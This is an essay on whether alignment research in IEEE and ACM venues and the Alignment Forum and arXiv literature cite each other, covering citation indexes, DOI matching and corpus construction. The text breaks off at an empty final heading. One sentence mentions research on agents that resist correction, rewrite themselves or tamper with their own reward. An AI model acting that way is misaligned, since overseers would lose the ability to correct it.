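# Do engineering-venue alignment papers and the forum and preprint safety literature cite each other?

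## Where alignment research is published

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that their designers and users intend. AI safety is a wider field that also includes accidents, misuse and attacks. Neither field has clear boundaries. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) defines alignment research as work on developing machine intelligence "in ways that achieve desirable outcomes and avoid adverse outcomes", which covers a good deal of policy as well as engineering.

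Some alignment research appears in engineering venues, meaning the conferences and journals of IEEE and ACM, the two big professional societies for engineers and computer scientists. Some belongs to the forum and preprint literature, which appears mainly as preprints on the server arXiv, as posts on the websites Alignment Forum and LessWrong, or on the research pages of AI companies. A third body of work goes to machine-learning conferences, which belong to neither society. The question is whether the first two groups cite each other, and what the research loses if they do not.

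### Engineering venues

IEEE (the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) and ACM (the Association for Computing Machinery) get income from both members' dues and publishing. Each keeps its papers in its own digital library and registers a DOI, a permanent identifier, for each paper. Computer scientists, unlike most other scientists, treat a conference paper as a finished publication, and a paper at a leading conference can help a career as much as a journal article.

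Authors submit a complete paper to such a conference by a fixed date. A committee sends it, usually without the authors' names, to several referees, who write reports. Many conferences let authors respond to the reports before the committee decides. Papers enter the proceedings only after this process, which commonly takes some months. Journals have no submission deadline, but they have more rounds of review, since an editor can return the same manuscript for revision more than once.

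An accepted paper is normally archival. *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, which describes a new peer-reviewed journal outside both societies, explains that an archival article is the "permanent, citable version of record" and that its authors may not publish the same work in another journal or conference. Workshop papers and posters usually aren't archival, so an author can show an early version at a workshop and publish the full one elsewhere.

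The alignment work in these venues follows the societies' older specialisms. At CHI, ACM's main conference on human-computer interaction, researchers study how people tell an AI assistant what they want and whether they notice when it does something different. Roboticists at ICRA, an IEEE conference, present robots that infer the goal of a task from a person's demonstrations or corrections. ICSE, which both societies sponsor, covers specifying and testing software, including software with learned components. SaTML, an IEEE conference, covers attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them, and ACM's FAccT covers fairness and accountability. The journal *ACM Computing Surveys* publishes long reviews of whole fields. Many of these papers never use the word "alignment", but work on a robot that learns from corrections what its owner wants, for example, is still alignment research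 by the definition above.

### The forum and preprint literature

Researchers post papers on arXiv themselves, often before any referee has seen them. The server became an independent non-profit in July 2026, after 25 years at Cornell University. A moderator looks at each submission and, according to *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the job, may get through 10 papers in about 10 minutes on a typical day. Moderators check that a paper is in the right subject area and would interest professional researchers. If it looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes up. A minute is enough to recognize a crank's paper but not to check a proof or an experiment, and arXiv's staff state that moderators are not referees.

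arXiv also screens people, more tightly than it used to. An email address from a reputable institution was once enough for a first submission. Since 21 January 2026, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported, a newcomer has needed the endorsement of an established arXiv author in the same field. In October 2026 arXiv added a limit on quantity, which now stands at two new papers per author per month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained the limit as a stopgap against a flood that AI tools are helping to drive: 40,363 submissions arrived in September 2026, against 20,569 in the same month of 2024.

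An earlier change at arXiv affects anyone who wants to survey the alignment field. Under the rule in *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's computer science section considers review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. The section had been receiving hundreds of reviews a month, and arXiv described many of them as "little more than annotated bibliographies" in its announcement, quoted by 404 Media. The rule doesn't apply to ordinary research papers (404 Media corrected a first version of its story that made the ban sound wider). Preprints usually come before journal acceptance, but a survey must now be accepted at a venue such as *ACM Computing Surveys* before it can be posted in the section.

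The team behind LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, built the Alignment Forum after considering and rejecting a journal and a conference. The forum replaced agentfoundations.org, a site for highly technical work that had grown up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, which announced a trial version in July 2018, the team complained that the old site was awkward to maintain and hard for newcomers to join. It also served a single school of thought, and the team wanted researchers from different schools to talk to each other. LessWrong's lead developer, Habryka (2018), announced the full launch on 29 October in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*.

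In the FAQ *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the Forum's team argues that a well-designed forum is now a better way to get researchers talking than journals or conferences, though these might once have been the best way. A forum publishes immediately, lets readers link to any part of it, and offers "distributed rating of quality", which the team also calls "peer review" (the quotation marks are the team's).

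Some 50 to 100 members of the Alignment Forum can post and comment without prior approval. Whatever they post also appears on LessWrong, where a much larger public can comment. The site counts members' votes on posts and comments in a separate score, so that the score reflects the opinion of technical researchers and not of LessWrong's readers at large. Members can also promote good LessWrong posts to the Forum. Since August 2021, outsiders have been able to submit work directly, though they may wait a few days for a decision. Membership is hard to get, and according to the FAQ, even people who already work on alignment professionally may not qualify.

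Members are screened long before they write a given post, and whoever reads the post judges it after publication. *An alignment journal features and policies* calls the feedback on forums and preprints "extremely uneven" and says that all but the most popular work often goes without deep expert review. The founders of the Alignment Journal wrote it, and they have an interest in finding fault with the venues theirs will compete with. But their complaint follows from how those venues are designed, because nobody assigns a reader to a neglected post, whereas a CHI submission gets referees even if few people would choose to read it.

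Company research pages have even less of a formal publication process. A laboratory can post a long technical report on its own site the day it is ready, without outside review.

The Forum and arXiv also tend to carry different kinds of work. Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment texts from both, used a language model to convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and grouped the results into five clusters with a standard algorithm. Theoretical work (on the foundations of agency, human values, and governance) tended to appear on the Forum, while applied work on trained agents and language models tended to appear on arXiv. Most Forum posts had one author or a handful, while a few arXiv papers had more than 60. The two sources overlapped, and the data stop in 2022, before much of the present field existed. Still, Forum posts and preprints differ enough that one could be well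 known among engineers and the other unknown to them.

The Alignment Journal aims to give some of this work proper peer review. *An Alignment Journal*, its first announcement, describes the target as research that deserves closer scrutiny than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal opened to all submissions in October 2026. It pays reviewers and normally requires authors to have already posted a preprint. Its editors say that for now they are unlikely to review papers on human-AI interaction or security engineering. These are two of the subjects on which the engineering venues do the most alignment work, so the journal is unlikely to publish both CHI authors and Forum theorists soon.

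### Machine-learning conferences

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the best-known machine-learning conferences, fit neither the engineering-venue category nor the forum and preprint category. Like CHI, they referee papers and publish archival proceedings, but neither IEEE nor ACM publishes those proceedings, and authors routinely post the same papers on arXiv. They review papers in yearly batches and can draw referees from the people who submitted them. The Alignment Journal's founders think these conferences overvalue short-term gains in capability, but credit them with "some strong AI safety and alignment content".

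A study that divides alignment research into engineering venues and the forum and preprint literature has to put machine-learning conferences in one group or the other, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose a hypothetical CHI paper has 40 references to alignment work: 25 to engineering venues, 12 to machine-learning conferences and 3 to the forum and preprint literature. If an analyst counts the machine-learning papers as preprints, because they are all on arXiv, 15 of the 40 references (37.5 per cent) are to the forum and preprint literature. If the analyst counts them with the engineering venues, because both have referees, only 3 are (7.5 per cent).

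Treating the machine-learning conferences as a separate group avoids this and also makes indirect contact visible. A CHI author and a Forum author may both cite the same NeurIPS paper, and pick up some of each other's ideas through it, without citing each other.

A single idea can also turn up in more than one group. In September 2018 Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student, published "Towards a New Impact Measure" on the Alignment Forum. To keep an AI agent from causing side effects, Turner proposed penalising it whenever an action changed how well it could pursue goals other than its own. In February 2019 Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli put a paper on arXiv, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, that developed the idea and tested it in small simulated grids. A year later the paper came out in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and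 society. ACM published that year's proceedings, so the paper counts as engineering-venue work.

Early users of the Forum expected its posts to feed into papers. One of them, complaining about how the trial site handled mathematical notation, wrote that parts of these essays "will eventually make its way into actual papers". This complicates counting citations, because a later author who wants to credit Turner's idea can cite the post, the preprint or the conference paper, and that choice affects which literature the citation is counted under.

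### Citation networks and co-authorship networks

In a citation network, each work is a point, with an arrow to every work it cites. To compare the two groups, an analyst labels each point as engineering-venue work or as forum and preprint literature, then counts the arrows from each group to the other. The two counts can differ, since forum authors might often cite robotics papers even if roboticists never cite forum posts.

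In a co-authorship network, each point is a person, and an undirected line joins any two people who have written a paper together. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli form a triangle because they wrote one paper together. In a citation network, that paper is a single point, with arrows to the works it cites, which may be by people the three have never met.

A researcher can cite anyone quickly and without permission, whereas writing a paper together takes months, requires everyone's consent, and often depends on a shared employer or supervisor. The absence of co-authored papers between two groups is therefore only weak evidence that they don't read each other's work. Conversely, a researcher may have co-authors in both groups and still, in each paper, cite only the group that will referee it.

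Citations are an imperfect record of what authors read. Authors copy references from one another, cite papers they have barely opened, and learn from things they never cite. But a citation at least shows that one author thought another's work worth pointing to, which is much more relevant to the question than a list of who has worked with whom.

In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues collected every arXiv paper that their core set of arXiv alignment papers cited and that was not already in the core set. They used this second set as a contrast to train a program to distinguish alignment research from neighboring AI research. The second set cannot show whether the two literatures cite each other, because it contains only arXiv papers. It leaves out any Forum posts, and any ICRA papers without preprints, that the core set cited.

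## How a reference becomes a citation link, and how forum posts drop out

Analysts usually build large citation networks by downloading links from a citation index, a database of works and the links between them, such as Scopus or OpenAlex. A reference, which is an entry in a work's bibliography, becomes a citation link only when software matches it to a record of the cited work. This matching succeeds for most references to journal articles but fails for most references to forum posts, so an index can show fewer citations between two literatures than their bibliographies contain.

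*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is a useful test case because it exists in several forms. The team had strong language models argue for opposite answers to a question about a text, to test whether a weaker judge who could not see the text could pick the right answer. Khan put the first version on arXiv on 9 February 2024 and the fourth on 25 July. The team also summarised the work in a post on the Alignment Forum. ICML accepted the paper that year and published it in the proceedings series PMLR.

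### The bibliography entry

An author who credits the debate result will probably cite the preprint or the ICML paper, if only because bibliography software has a ready-made form for them. An idea that exists only as a forum post is harder to cite. BibTeX, which many computer scientists use for their references, has standard entry types for articles and conference papers but none for web pages. Authors enter a post as "miscellaneous" and add its address, or they enter it as some other type of source. A laboratory's web page is hard to cite for the same reason, and it often has a company as its author and no clear date.

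Such references are a small part of what AI researchers cite, at least in surveys. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) checked all 9,281 references in 50 surveys of large language models and generative AI submitted to arXiv between September 2025 and January 2026. İlter's software classed 261 of them as grey literature, such as web pages, software and datasets. A manual check found 79 more, most often blog posts, model cards (developers' descriptions of their models), technical reports and theses. Together they make up 3.7 per cent of the references, and posts and laboratory pages can account for only part of that. With so few, losing a handful can remove every visible link between a survey and the forums.

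Authors sometimes rename their preprints, and arXiv's automated interface gives only the latest title, so a correct reference to an early version can look like a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. İlter therefore also compared each reference with the title of the first version.

### The publisher's deposit

When ACM or IEEE publishes a paper, it registers the DOI with Crossref, a non-profit DOI agency for academic publishers. According to Crossref's *How do I spot a fake "DOI"?* (2025), the publisher submits the title, authors, date and current web address, and from then on anyone who looks up the DOI reaches the paper. Crossref is one of twelve DOI agencies worldwide and the most important one for engineering venues. arXiv uses another, DataCite.

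The publisher can also send the paper's reference list. Crossref encourages this but requires it only of publishers that want to use its service for finding out who cites their papers, according to Crossref's *Retrieving identifiers for deposited references*.

Publishers can attach a DOI to a reference before sending it to Crossref, but Tkaczyk (2019), in *What if I told you that bibliographic references can be structured*, a post on Crossref's blog, reported that they had not done so for 71 per cent of the references that Crossref could analyse. This 71 per cent was made up of 43 per cent with only separate fields, such as author, year and journal, 11 per cent with only a line of text, and 17 per cent with both. For the other 29 per cent, Crossref accepted the DOI that the publisher had supplied without checking it.

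That trust lets through both faulty DOIs and invented references. *Identifying and correcting invalid citations due to DOI errors in Crossref data* (Cioffi, Coppini and colleagues, 2021) studies citations that fail because the DOI in the record is faulty. *OpenAlex* (Borrego and Urbano, 2025), a review of that index, describes an investigation by Besançon and colleagues of three journals from a single publisher. At least 9 per cent of the references that the publisher had deposited for these journals did not appear in the articles, and Crossref passed the invented references on to the indexes that use its data. Nobody has reported anything similar at IEEE or ACM, but a Crossref record contains only what the publisher says is in a bibliography, so an analyst should compare a few records with the printed reference lists before relying on thousands of them.

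If a CHI paper cites a forum post, the reference is usually kept at this step, since the publisher can deposit it as plain text. Forum posts and laboratory web pages also cite things, mostly through hyperlinks in their sentences, but no publisher sends those hyperlinks to Crossref. An index that depends on Crossref deposits could therefore contain a link from a CHI paper to a forum post, but not the reverse. arXiv preprints bypass Crossref too, because their DOIs come from DataCite, so an index has to get their references some other way, usually by extracting them from the text.

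### Matching by DOI or by text

When a publisher deposits a reference without a DOI, Crossref's software compares it with Crossref's records and sends any DOI it finds back to the publisher. Crossref retries unmatched references from time to time, so a reference to a paper whose publisher was slow to register it may get a link months later.

The comparison has to tolerate mistakes, because authors abbreviate journal names and mistype page numbers. For a journal article, Edifix, a commercial tool that publishers use to find DOIs, compares the authors, title, journal, volume, issue, page and date. If most of these agree exactly, it accepts the match despite a garbled title or a wrong author, according to Inera's help page *Why does this reference link not link to Crossref*.

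A forum post has no volume, issue or page, so a matcher can use only the title and author, and titles alone are unreliable. İlter measured the similarity of two titles by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. A similarity of 85 per cent or more counted as a match, and anything between 50 and 85 per cent as a partial match. This still let through pairs of titles that differed only in one crucial word, so İlter also required every substantial word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record.

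Better matching software would not help with forum posts, however, because LessWrong and the Alignment Forum don't register DOIs for them. However often Crossref retries the reference, it will find no record. Laboratory pages usually go unmatched for the same reason. The sites choose not to register DOIs, although blog posts can have them. Crossref registers DOIs for its own blog posts, under a prefix (the number before the slash in a DOI) reserved for them.

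arXiv preprints are in an odder position, since they do have DOIs. Inera states that Edifix retrieves a preprint's DOI if somebody deposited it with Crossref. Biologists benefit from this because bioRxiv, their main preprint server, registers with Crossref. arXiv registers with DataCite, so a tool that searches only Crossref will not find a computer scientist's preprint, even though its DOI works perfectly well. The debate paper loses out twice. Its arXiv DOI is at DataCite, and PMLR doesn't register DOIs at all, so Crossref has no proper record of either version.

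A DOI can also be missing by mistake. According to *How does the ACL Anthology use Digital Object Identifiers (DOIs)?*, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language processing, has assigned its own DOIs since 2014. If a reference to a recent paper from one of these conferences has no DOI in a Crossref record, someone probably failed to match the reference to its DOI. The field is correctly empty for a LessWrong post, so an analyst who looks only at the field can't tell whether the DOI is missing or never existed.

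### What the indexes keep

Crossref now has more than 2 billion citation links between its records, and the big indexes build on these to different degrees.

OpenAlex, a free index that a non-profit launched in 2022, is the obvious choice for anyone without a subscription. It combines data from Crossref, DataCite and a discontinued Microsoft database. In November 2025 it held 271.3 million works, plus an optional set of 192 million lower-quality records. It covers preprints well. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) used DOIs to look up 3,084,686 preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and several other servers, and found 3,015,656 of them (97.8 per cent) in OpenAlex.

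An index can have a record for a preprint and still miss citations to it. Borrego and Urbano found no references for 64 per cent of the works in OpenAlex's standard set. Some, such as editorials, may never have had any. But the most cited work in the group, the manual for the statistical programming language R, lists nine references. They also compared one article's nine references with its OpenAlex record and found only five. The missing four were three publications by the US Department of Education and a book by the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, which OpenAlex does index. The three government publications resemble a laboratory's technical report, since each has an institution as its author and wasn't published in a journal.

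OpenAlex discards references to works it doesn't cover, such as forum posts. Scopus and Web of Science, the two main subscription indexes, keep them as secondary entries. A search won't return the post as a document, but the index still records that somebody cited it. An analyst could therefore search the secondary entries of IEEE papers for "Alignment Forum" or "LessWrong" in Scopus or Web of Science, but not in OpenAlex.

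Studies disagree about how many references OpenAlex misses overall. Borrego and Urbano report a comparison by Culbert and colleagues of 16.8 million recent publications covered by OpenAlex, Web of Science and Scopus. OpenAlex had 586 million references for them, against 725 million in Web of Science and 727 million in Scopus. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025), which reviews such comparisons, mentions one that found OpenAlex's reference coverage equal to or slightly better than that of the other two, and another, on African publications, that found it worse. A further result from Culbert and colleagues helps reconcile these findings. OpenAlex did about as well as the others on references to works that it indexes, so much of the shortfall probably consists of references to works that it doesn't. Forum posts are among the works it doesn't index, so the more favourable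 studies don't show that OpenAlex captures references to them.

Scopus and Web of Science limit preprints more than OpenAlex does. Scopus began adding arXiv preprints to its author profiles in 2021 but leaves them out of its citation counts. Web of Science launched a separate Preprint Citation Index in 2023 instead of adding preprints to the Core Collection, which most citation studies use. An analyst who downloads only the Core Collection will find a preprint mainly as a secondary entry, much like a forum post.

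Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI, is probably the best of the five for links between preprints. It takes in arXiv papers directly and extracts references from their text, so its links don't depend on Crossref finding a DOI first. It doesn't regularly take in forum posts. Google Scholar covers the most because it indexes the full text of academic documents across the web, with less control over quality. It also lists some works only because other documents cite them, so a much-cited forum post can appear there. But Google offers no bulk download of the links, which rules it out for a large network.

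### The references of one alignment survey

"AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey" by Ji and colleagues appeared online in *ACM Computing Surveys* in November 2025. Its Crossref record lists 225 references. By a rough hand count, seven (3 per cent) are Alignment Forum or LessWrong posts, none of which has a DOI. About 49 (22 per cent) are labelled arXiv, and nearly all of those also lack a DOI. Five are papers from IEEE venues, and another seven have a DOI with ACM's prefix, 10.1145.

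An ACM journal published a survey that cites seven forum posts and the same number of papers with ACM's DOI prefix. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that engineering venues ignore the forums. An analyst who kept only references with DOIs would miss it, because that would remove all seven posts and almost all the preprints but keep the seven ACM papers.

One of the posts is recorded as "In Proceedings of the Alignment Forum", although the Forum has no proceedings. Somebody probably entered the post as a conference paper, and the bibliography software added the usual wording. A program that sorts references by looking for the word "Proceedings" would classify it as a conference paper.

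The arXiv label records how the citing paper listed a work, not where the work was eventually published, so some of the 49 may have later appeared at a conference. Some may also not be about alignment. The ACM figure is a minimum because it leaves out any ACM paper for which the matching failed.

A survey is an unusual kind of paper to judge by because it is meant to cover a field, and a survey of alignment that left out the forums altogether would have an obvious gap. An ICRA paper about one robot, with 30 references, doesn't need that coverage and may well cite no forum posts. Jiang and colleagues published another alignment survey in the same volume, with 234 references, and counting all the forum posts among them would help to show whether seven is a lot or a little for this journal. Even so, two surveys from one ACM journal would not be enough to generalize to IEEE's journals or to ordinary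 conference papers at either society, and no number of surveys in engineering venues can show whether forum authors cite engineers.

### Identifiers that begin with 10.5555

The DOI prefix 10.1145 mostly works for identifying ACM papers, but the prefix 10.5555 is misleading. ACM's digital library also lists papers from other publishers, including those from ICML and NeurIPS. When such a paper has no DOI, the library shows in its place an identifier that starts with 10.5555, followed by a number in the same style as ACM's own. These identifiers look like DOIs, but Crossref doesn't use the prefix for valid publications.

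The Ji record contains a 10.5555 identifier that probably belongs to the debate paper, judging by its position in the alphabetical run of ICML papers for 2024. The identifier could have entered the record when an author copied the reference from ACM's site, the identifier ended up in the DOI field, and the publisher deposited it with Crossref, which accepts the publisher's DOI without checking. The record then appears to link to an ACM paper, but the work is a machine-learning paper that ACM did not publish, and the identifier is not a valid DOI. Anyone who sorts works by the site that lists them, or who mistakes 10.5555 for a second ACM prefix, will count a machine-learning paper as engineering-venue work.

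Some identifiers with this prefix do lead to Crossref records, because Crossref uses 10.5555 itself. In *Crossref test account prefixes*, a thread on Crossref's community forum, Poppy counted 317,771 records under the prefix, found that OpenAlex had taken in some of them, and asked whether any were genuine publications. A Crossref staff member replied that it was safe to assume none were. Crossref had used the prefix for tests and to hold DOIs that publishers had created by mistake. It now replaces the details of those mistaken records with dummy text, but it didn't always, so a few still show a real work's title and authors. The staff member added that it would be ideal if OpenAlex stopped indexing the prefix.

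Crossref recommends looking up any suspicious DOI to see whether it leads to the work, which should catch most of the 10.5555 entries. But even a working DOI can mislead about the venue, because its prefix shows who registered it, not who ran the conference. The name of the conference or journal is a safer guide. Before 2012, for example, ACM assigned the DOIs for the Association for Computational Linguistics, a separate society with its own conferences.

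### Working from the bibliographies themselves

The alternative is to skip the indexes and read the references in the papers, but this introduces other errors. The first version of İlter's audit extracted references from PDF files and reported that 17 per cent of the citations in the 50 surveys led to no identifiable work, which İlter took as a sign that language models were widely inventing citations. After a reader's question, İlter checked again and found that the software had recovered no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. It had also joined DOIs to the text that followed them, which made valid identifiers look fake.

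For the second version, İlter used the source files that authors upload to arXiv, where each reference is a separate entry. The number of references rose from 5,514 to 9,281. Only 13 of the 9,012 that İlter could check as scholarly works (0.14 per cent) were fabricated.

İlter ran a second search for the doubtful references and found no match for 138. Seven of these were fabrications, and 57 were grey literature, including blog posts, which the search missed because it covered only arXiv and OpenAlex. An automatic pipeline would have discarded those 57 as errors, even though they are exactly the references someone studying alignment would want.

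İlter's method suits engineering papers that are also on arXiv. For an IEEE paper with no preprint, an analyst would have to take the reference list from the publisher's page or, failing that, from the PDF. Forum posts need a separate program that collects the hyperlinks from each page and identifies which ones point to papers. Many will point to an arXiv copy of a paper published at CHI or ICRA, and the program has to match that copy to the published version.

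## Choosing the papers and assigning them to a side

Counting citations between engineering venues and the forum and preprint literature requires a list of works and a label assigning each one to a side. Researchers who survey AI safety have built such lists by querying a database, following citations outward from a few well-known papers, or downloading everything on a particular site. Each method favours some papers over others, and the bias can be large enough to make the two literatures look divided when they aren't, or the reverse.

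### Database queries

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Papers also had to contain a word connected with a stage of a system's life, such as "design", "deploy" or "delete", but this condition can't have excluded many, because "model", "data" and "system" also counted. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers.

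Because the two indexes cover preprints poorly, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh added 117 papers by snowball sampling, which meant following citations from 11 influential papers. These included the arXiv preprint "AI safety via debate" and two surveys from *ACM Computing Surveys*. They then read titles and abstracts, followed by full texts, and rejected papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no safety motivation, or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 of the 2,783 papers, or about 14 per cent.

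So much reading is necessary because the search words have other meanings. "Alignment" can also mean matching up two images of the same scene or, in biology, matching up genetic sequences. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, had to set their Scopus search to exclude papers that mentioned genomes or protein sequences.

For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) started with 37,260 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, the online archive of computational linguistics, and kept the 1,089 that contained at least two words from a list including "alignment", "value", "feedback" and "preferences". They then used software to group these by topic and removed the groups that were plainly about something else, such as medical text, which left 790. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts and judged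 497 to be about alignment, so more than a third of the papers that passed both filters were false positives.

The opposite error, missing a relevant paper, is harder to measure because missed papers don't appear in the search results. For example, a robotics paper on learning from a person's corrections may contain none of the search words.

Queries also miss whatever the database doesn't hold. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge leaving out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they describe as "central platforms" for some communities. McKinlay and colleagues leave out such sites too. They add that Scopus lacks most workshops and a significant number of computer science conferences, so a Scopus query can miss engineering work as well.

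A query can still find preprints if the databases include them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Of its 112 papers, 35 are arXiv preprints, 40 are journal articles and 31 are conference papers. Even so, it includes seven more works that were added by hand, partly because its databases didn't index some of them.

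### Expansion from seed papers

Snowball sampling can also supply the whole corpus. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied what alignment researchers mean by human values. They chose four highly cited seed papers and used Semantic Scholar to find papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They found 576 and kept the 94 that treated value alignment as a central concern.

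Of these papers, 82 per cent used preferences to stand in for values, and only 9 per cent based values on principles. The study also found that 87 per cent used some form of utility maximization, which here means training a model to score as highly as possible on a function that represents people's preferences.

But all four seed papers deal with training models on human preferences. Researchers usually have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind they chose. Papers that cite this work will often use the same method, which has utility maximization built into it. Smart and colleagues themselves say that this makes the 87 per cent unsurprising. The figure is good evidence about papers descended from those four, but much weaker evidence about research on value alignment in general.

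McKinlay and colleagues searched Scopus for much the same subject and found a very different literature. Their 172 papers are largely about machine ethics, social norms and multi-agent systems. Some of the difference also comes from the extra searches they ran for "virtue ethics", "social contract" and multi-agent systems after noticing these topics in the early results.

Seeds cause a worse problem in a citation study, because they select papers by their citations, which are what the study is meant to measure. Suppose engineering venues have published 1,000 alignment papers, and 50 of them cite at least one of a handful of famous preprints. An analyst who uses those preprints as seeds will collect the 50 and miss the other 950. Every engineering paper in the corpus will then cite the forum and preprint literature, although only 5% of the published papers cite those seeds.

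*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 LessWrong post, shows how strong this selection can get. Its author started with about 350 papers and collected every paper that cited at least three of them, about 8,000 in all. Anthropic's model Claude then summarised the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. The database now has close to 4,000 papers and is useful for finding related work, but the author admits that it leans towards the starting papers and under-represents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv version. It also leaves out the papers that a study of isolation most needs, such as an ICRA paper that cites fewer than three of the starting papers.

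An analyst who has to use seed papers could choose a separate set for each side, and look for engineering papers only through citations to other engineering papers. The corpus would still favour well-connected work, but no engineering paper would be included because it cited the other side.

### Collection by platform

Kirchner and colleagues downloaded the forums instead of using search terms to find posts. Their 2022 dataset has 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 707 alignment papers from arXiv and 28,259 posts from LessWrong (a table in the same paper has 28,252). They included the LessWrong posts for comparison and used only the Alignment Forum and arXiv in the main analysis.

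Any post qualified for the Forum half unless it announced an event. For the arXiv half, the team extended a 2020 bibliography with papers from two other reading lists, a newsletter and papers they had found themselves, then removed anything that wasn't about alignment. One of the reading lists was an Alignment Forum post. An engineering paper was therefore much more likely to be included if somebody close to the forums had already noticed it.

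The clustering described earlier produced these groups, which the team named after looking at their most prolific authors:

| Cluster | Subject | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 |
| Value alignment | Working out human preferences and keeping AI from violating them | 670 |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 |
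| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reward | 567 |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | 383 |

The number of arXiv papers seemed to fall sharply after 2019 while Forum posts kept increasing. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed newer papers, so they looked for them with the program mentioned earlier, a classifier trained to separate the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other arXiv papers that those 707 cited. Its AUC was 0.75, which means that, given one paper of each kind, it would score the alignment paper higher about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. The team ran it on arXiv's cs.AI section and added the 4,621 papers that scored above 75 per cent. This was more than six times the original collection, and the apparent decline disappeared.

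This classifier's training data is a problem for a citation study. If an alignment preprint cited a robotics paper that wasn't already in the collection, the robotics paper became a training example of what alignment research is *not*. Some of those examples were surely correct, but the method assumes in advance where alignment ends and neighbouring engineering begins.

Volunteers at AI Safety Info, a site that answers questions about AI risk, have since replaced the dataset with the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which has 14,271 documents. Besides the Alignment Forum and arXiv, it covers many blogs, OpenAI's research page, DeepMind's technical blogs and Transformer Circuits, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. Its records have fields for a paper's DOI, its journal and the titles in its bibliography, which would help trace citations. However, it includes only selected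 LessWrong posts and does not list the ACM or IEEE digital libraries among its sources.

The public copy is also out of date, according to one of its developers, who commented on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* and recommended working from the code. The post's author has begun using that code to add forum posts to the newer database. Anyone starting a citation study today would probably have to collect the forum posts again.

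### Two corpora with different subjects

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped their field by linking terms that appeared in the same title or abstract. The largest of the four clusters concerns people and society, and includes terms related to trust, accountability and safety assurance. Another covers safe reinforcement learning, mostly the control of agents under constraints. A third covers supervised learning, mainly classifiers that must handle noisy data, and the last covers adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to make a model fail.

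When they sorted the papers by the risk each addressed, noise and outliers was the largest category and undesirable behaviour the smallest. The latter includes agents that resist correction, rewrite themselves or tamper with their own reward, which are familiar topics on the Alignment Forum. Kirchner and colleagues' largest cluster, by contrast, was alignment foundations, and most of it came from the Forum.

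The corpora overlap in reinforcement learning. The most prolific authors in the agent alignment cluster were Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who all work on robotics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's papers include work on inferring a person's goals from behaviour.

A fair test has to compare works on the same subject, such as learning goals from human feedback, where each side has something the other could use. Treating one corpus as the engineering side and the other as the forum side would turn up few citations between them, but this would prove very little, because someone who trains a classifier on mislabelled data has no particular reason to cite a post about the foundations of agency. Both corpora also predate most of the current research on language models.

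The best way to build a corpus for a direct test is probably to collect whole venues on both sides and then filter by subject. This is more practical than it used to be. Silva and Oduro (*Whose Safety?*, 2026) collected 69,344 papers from ten conferences and used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of all but 54, which had no usable abstract. Someone could do the same for CHI, ICRA and SaTML, and for the Alignment Forum.

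### Merging the versions of one work

The same work can enter a corpus more than once. "AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey" by Ji and colleagues appeared on arXiv in 2023 and in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025. Smart and colleagues cite it with the 2023 date, and Dönmez and Falenska with the 2025 date. An analyst who keeps a separate record for each version will put the survey on both sides and split its citations between them.

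The analyst should give each work a single entry that lists its versions and their dates, and credit every citation to that entry. To match versions, the analyst should look first for a shared identifier, such as an arXiv number, and otherwise compare authors and titles. Versions may have different bibliographies, for instance because a referee asked for more references, so the study should use the bibliography of whichever version decides the work's side.

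Laboratory web pages also need to be merged with the arXiv records of the same papers. A former member of the Transformer Circuits team, commenting on the LessWrong database, had overlooked the arXiv copies of the team's papers because those copies had almost no citations. Presumably most people cite the web pages. Keeping only the arXiv records would make this work look almost unread.

Forum posts are harder to sort into entries. The Alignment Forum post about the debate experiment by Khan and colleagues summarises the paper, so it belongs in the same entry. Alexander Turner wrote his 2018 post on side effects before the experiments were run and the co-authors joined, so it is better treated as a separate work from the later paper. But if the later paper cites the post, a program would count this self-citation as an engineering paper drawing on the forums. Excluding self-citations prevents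 this error.

### First venue or final venue

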